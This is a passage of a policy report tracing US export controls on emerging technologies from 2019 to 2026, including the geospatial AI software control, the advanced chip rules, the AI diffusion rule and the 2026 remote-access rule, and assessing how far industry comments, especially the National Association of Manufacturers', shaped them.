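In the table, "comment first" means companies could comment on a specific proposed control before it took effect. The 2018 notice covered only general categories, so comments on it do not count.

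| Date | Control | Legal basis | Narrow? | Multilateral? | Comment first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Five technologies from the Wassenaar Arrangement | Section 1758 | Yes | Yes | No |
| January 2020 | AI software for analysing geospatial imagery | Section 1758 | Yes | No | No |
| June 2020 | Chemical precursors and biological equipment | Section 1758 | Yes | Yes | No |
| October 2020 | Six technologies from the Wassenaar Arrangement | Section 1758 | Yes | Yes | No |
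| October 2022 | Advanced chips and chipmaking tools | General powers | Partly | No | No |
| January 2023 | Four marine toxins | Section 1758 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| September 2024 | Quantum computers, metal 3D printers, chip technology | General powers | Mostly | Partly | No |
| December 2024 | Peptide synthesizers | Section 1758 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule | General powers | No | No | No |
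| November 2026 | Remote access to AI chips | General powers | Partly | No | No |

### 2019: five technologies and no broad list

On 18 July 2019, six months after the comment period closed, Senator Mike Crapo said at a hearing that BIS was still "busy poring over" the responses. Crapo, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, thought BIS was very unlikely to designate all of AI, according to the committee's *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020). Nobody from the administration testified, so this was only his forecast. Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS, told the same hearing that a list was hard to write because officials can't describe a new technology precisely enough for a regulation until people apply it in fairly specific ways. He advised them to wait until military uses began to "jell" and then control those uses, with allies if possible.

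BIS had issued one relevant rule by then. On 23 May 2019 it added five technologies to the Commerce Control List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies Agreed at Wassenaar Arrangement* (2019):

- certain microwave transistors, which have uses in radar and mobile phone networks;
- software that keeps electronics running after an electromagnetic pulse;
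- encryption designed to resist quantum computers;
- underwater listening devices useful against submarines;
- aircraft built or modified to launch space rockets.

The entries were narrow. The transistor entry, for instance, set a minimum power output across a stated range of frequencies. The rule took effect on the day of publication, and BIS did not first publish a proposed version for companies to comment on.

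The comments could hardly have influenced the choice of these five technologies, because Wassenaar's members had agreed on them in December 2018, before the comment period closed. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Imposes Controls on Five Types of ‘Emerging Technologies’* noted that BIS had still not announced whether it would propose unilateral controls.

### January 2020: software for geospatial imagery

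On 6 January 2020 BIS imposed a unilateral control on a type of AI software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of AI system often used to recognise images. The software also had to do all of the following:

1. let the user mark objects such as vehicles or houses in the imagery, to collect samples with and without the object of interest;
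2. adjust the samples that show the object for differences in scale, colour and rotation;
3. train the network on the samples;
4. use the trained network to find the object in geospatial imagery by matching rotational patterns.

The control did not cover a program that lacked even one of these functions, so the entry was far narrower than "computer vision", the term in the 2018 notice. A developer might also avoid the control by removing one feature, which was the weakness Nikakhtar described.

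Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, so the control covered sales to Germany as well as China. BIS put the control into force immediately and accepted comments until 6 March.

BIS controlled the software through a temporary category it had created in 2012. A control in this category lasts one year unless BIS extends it, and the government must propose the control to the relevant multilateral body, in this case Wassenaar. BIS extended the control in January 2021, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021). *Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis*, by BIS officials Gonzalez and Koren, later reported that the only unilateral control under Section 1758 had expired in January 2023. That must be the control on this software, which would then have returned to EAR99 under the category's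 rules.

The control ended after three years, evidently because Wassenaar had not adopted it. The chipmakers had asked for unilateral controls to be treated roughly this way, and NAM had made a similar request in 2009. But BIS's regulations included the one-year limit before any of the 2019 comments.

### The other controls of 2020

In June 2020 BIS added controls on 24 chemical weapons precursors and one type of chamber for growing biological cultures, according to *Emerging Technologies* (Tongele, 2020), a seminar presentation given on BIS's behalf. These controls came from the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate controls on items useful for chemical and biological weapons.

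BIS added controls on six more technologies on 5 October, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Publishes New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2020). Wassenaar's members had agreed to these controls in December 2019. Two of the technologies concerned the production of advanced chips, two were tools for surveillance or for extracting data from computers, and one was a sub-orbital aircraft. The sixth, machine tools that combine 3D printing with computer-controlled cutting, mattered most to ordinary manufacturers. In 2018 BIS had listed all of additive manufacturing as a candidate for control, so the new control was much narrower than they might have feared.

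The August 2020 notice on foundational technologies, on which NAM also commented, was vaguer than the 2018 notice because it named no technologies. BIS said it planned to examine items classified as EAR99 and items controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. These are among the least restricted products in the export control system.

### Critics of the pace

In 2021, a policy analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote in *Unfinished Business* that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities" (Rafaelof, 2021). BIS had received 246 responses to the 2018 notice but still hadn't finished a list of emerging technologies. In June 2018 it had assigned an advisory committee to help identify them, but the committee didn't meet under its new mandate until May 2020.

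Rafaelof was mainly worried about foreign investment. Without a BIS control, many AI companies had no duty to notify CFIUS when foreigners invested in them. Foreign investors put just over $17 billion into American AI startups in 2019 and 2020, and she thought clear definitions would have triggered mandatory filings for some of those deals. She did not estimate how many, and the $17 billion includes investors from every country, not just China.

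CFIUS could also act without a list. Rafaelof reported that in May 2020 CFIUS stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic suits, from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors. Trade lawyers told Export Compliance Daily (2021) that despite the delay, CFIUS was still catching deals that companies had failed to report, especially in semiconductors.

Jeremy Pelter, the acting head of BIS, answered the commission that September. In *Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter* (2021), he said that BIS had identified 37 emerging technologies and that multilateral bodies had adopted controls on 36 of them. He said BIS would not create a separate list because it added each technology to the existing Commerce Control List. The statute supports him on this, since Congress ordered an ongoing process rather than a finished list.

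His total matches the sum of the five technologies from 2019, the geospatial software, the 25 items from June 2020 and the six from October 2020. About two-thirds of these were chemical precursors. Only the geospatial software was specifically about AI, so Rafaelof was right that BIS had made little progress on AI. Pelter acknowledged that BIS had done much of this work through the multilateral bodies before ECRA existed, so the agency was counting as Section 1758 controls many that it might have adopted anyway.

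Pelter gave two main reasons for going slowly. Officials found it hard to define technologies that were still theoretical, and in many fields the United States was only one of several leading countries. On the second point he made the same argument as industry about rival suppliers and lost research money. As evidence he cited BIS studies of the satellite industry. The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05, after the United States tightened its export rules. The fall may have had other causes, but the studies also recorded specific lost sales, averaging $588 million a year from 2003 to 2006.

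Pelter told the commission that he took its criticism "to heart" and would consider ways to speed up, but that BIS would not give up its multilateral work in order to publish controls faster (Export Compliance Daily, 2021).

### 2022: BIS stops separating "emerging" from "foundational"

In May 2022 BIS proposed controls on four marine toxins. In the proposal, *Commerce Control List* (2022), it admitted that sorting technologies into the two categories had sometimes delayed controls, and said it would call them all "Section 1758 technologies" from then on. The toxins occur in nature and are not new, but new methods had made them easier to produce and purify, so officials could have put them in either category.

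After the change, BIS no longer had to decide whether a widely used machine was too mature to be "emerging". A control still had the same legal effect, including on foreign investment.

BIS also became more willing to ask for comments on specific controls. It noted that Section 1758 requires a notice and comment period, and gave the public 30 days to comment on the toxins. BIS had proposed to control them unilaterally, but the Australia Group then adopted the control, and BIS added the toxins to its control list in January 2023 through the Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023).

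BIS took longer with peptide synthesizers, which assemble short chains of amino acids, mainly for research and medicines, but could also make some toxins. It asked about them in September 2022 and received five comments, according to the National Law Review. One commenter said that the only toxins the machines could realistically produce were a group called conotoxins. Gonzalez and Koren noted that British and Swedish companies also made such equipment, so the United States needed its partners to adopt the control too.

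BIS took 27 months after the request for comments to control this one kind of laboratory machine. The final rule, issued in December 2024, covered only machines that were at least partly automated and could make one millimole (a measure of chemical quantity) or more at a time. Of all BIS's actions, this rule is perhaps the closest to what industry had asked for in 2019.

### Did the comments influence BIS?

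The May 2022 proposal contains the only known statement by BIS about how the comments affected a decision. BIS said it had dropped the distinction between emerging and foundational technologies partly because of "a review of certain comments" on the 2018 and 2020 notices, along with consultations between agencies and its own experience. It did not name the commenters. It also rejected requests to define foundational technologies by specific parameters, because it thought the suggested parameters did not distinguish them from emerging technologies.

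So some comments contributed to a decision about terminology, but there is no evidence that NAM's were among them or that any comment kept a particular technology off the control list.

BIS's later conduct partly matched NAM's two known requests, but the measures involved predated the 2018 notice. The geospatial control came up for renewal every year under a rule from 2012. An advisory committee gave BIS regular contact with people from industry, and BIS had given it that new mandate five months before the notice. The preference for multilateral controls is not evidence of NAM's influence either, because Congress had already written it into ECRA. Pelter relied on the statute and on BIS's experience when he defended that preference.

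### The turn to AI hardware

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips. It also restricted the help Americans could give advanced Chinese chip factories. A year later it extended the equipment controls, which already covered China and Macau, to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The 2023 equipment changes took effect on 17 November, and comments were due a month later.

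Judging by BIS's own figures, the chip controls did not rest on Section 1758. Gonzalez and Koren counted 47 controls under that section, of which 46 came from Wassenaar or the Australia Group and the other had expired. The chip controls fit neither description. Section 1753 of ECRA gives BIS a general power to regulate exports, and Section 1762 lets it issue rules without advance comment, as BIS explained in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). By using its general powers, BIS avoided the notice and comment period that Section 1758 requires.

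The chip controls had technical thresholds, which made them narrower than the "AI chipsets" category in the 2018 notice. But they still covered some of the industry's most commercially valuable products. They were unilateral at first, although some allies later adopted controls on chipmaking equipment.

BIS sometimes applied the foreign availability test that NAM had long wanted. In 2015 it removed its national security controls on one type of dry etching equipment, which cuts patterns into chips, after officials had visited a Chinese producer of such equipment. In 2023 it imposed controls on newer, atomically precise versions, which Gonzalez and Koren said were available only from Wassenaar countries.

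BIS's September 2024 rule came closer to a control shared with allies. It covered quantum computers, metal 3D printers, advanced chipmaking equipment and the technology for a new type of transistor, according to Thomas (2024), in *New Export Controls on Critical Technologies Announced*, written for a trade association of machine-tool makers. BIS required licences worldwide but made an exception for exports to countries with comparable controls, so manufacturers could more easily sell metal printers there. The exception rewarded allies for adopting the controls, and BIS did not need unanimous consent from Wassenaar's members. Companies could comment until 5 November, but the rule was already in force.

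### The AI diffusion rule and NAM's objection

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued its broadest AI controls, the AI diffusion rule. The rule required licences worldwide for advanced AI chips, with exceptions, and controlled the weights of some closed AI models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Weights are the numerical values that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

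NAM and five other groups wrote to Biden the same day, asking him to stop publishing last-minute rules that BIS had developed without consulting industry (NFTC, *Export Controls Rulemaking*, 2025). They objected to the diffusion rule and to another chip rule they expected soon. They argued that unilateral controls could cause American companies to lose their market leadership, and that the administration had neglected the multilateral coordination that makes controls effective. They also accepted that the government should regulate critical technologies in a "targeted and effective manner".

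The groups' complaint about the lack of consultation was fair, since BIS had not published a proposal first. But they exaggerated when they called its conduct an "unprecedented abandonment" of regulatory norms. BIS had put the geospatial control into force without advance comment five years earlier, and had done the same with the chip controls. The groups also complained of rules that demanded immediate compliance, but exporters did not have to comply with most of the diffusion rule until 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Comments were due the same day.

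In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Companies and allied governments had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). NAM got the result it wanted on this rule, but the effect of its letter cannot be separated from that of the many other opponents and the change of administration.

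### Controls since 2025

After dropping the diffusion rule, BIS tightened some controls and relaxed others. In September 2025 it extended restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates, which addressed the evasion Nikakhtar had described. It suspended that rule in November, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. In January 2026 it eased its policy on sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and similar or weaker chips. Exporters still needed a licence, but BIS would judge applications case by case instead of presuming a denial, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In May it reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply controlled chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, even at sites outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

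NAM sent recommendations on AI and semiconductors to a House subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade during this period. Its account, *NAM to House*, has no date but was online by July 2026. NAM supported wide access to open-source and open-weight AI models, whose weights anyone can download. On semiconductors, it wanted "full participation in global markets" and cooperation with allies. It also warned against "overly broad national security approaches" that could harm competitiveness. These positions resemble its earlier ones on export controls. However, they concerned bills in Congress, and the account does not mention the BIS chip rules.

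Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Under the newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster. That is roughly the combined rating of 760 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip introduced in 2022.

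The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, but it also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States. Commerce threatened measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This puts pressure on other governments, whereas NAM and its allies had wanted controls agreed with them. The same rule formally repealed the diffusion rule.

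In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Companies and trade associations have until 19 January 2027 to send BIS comments.
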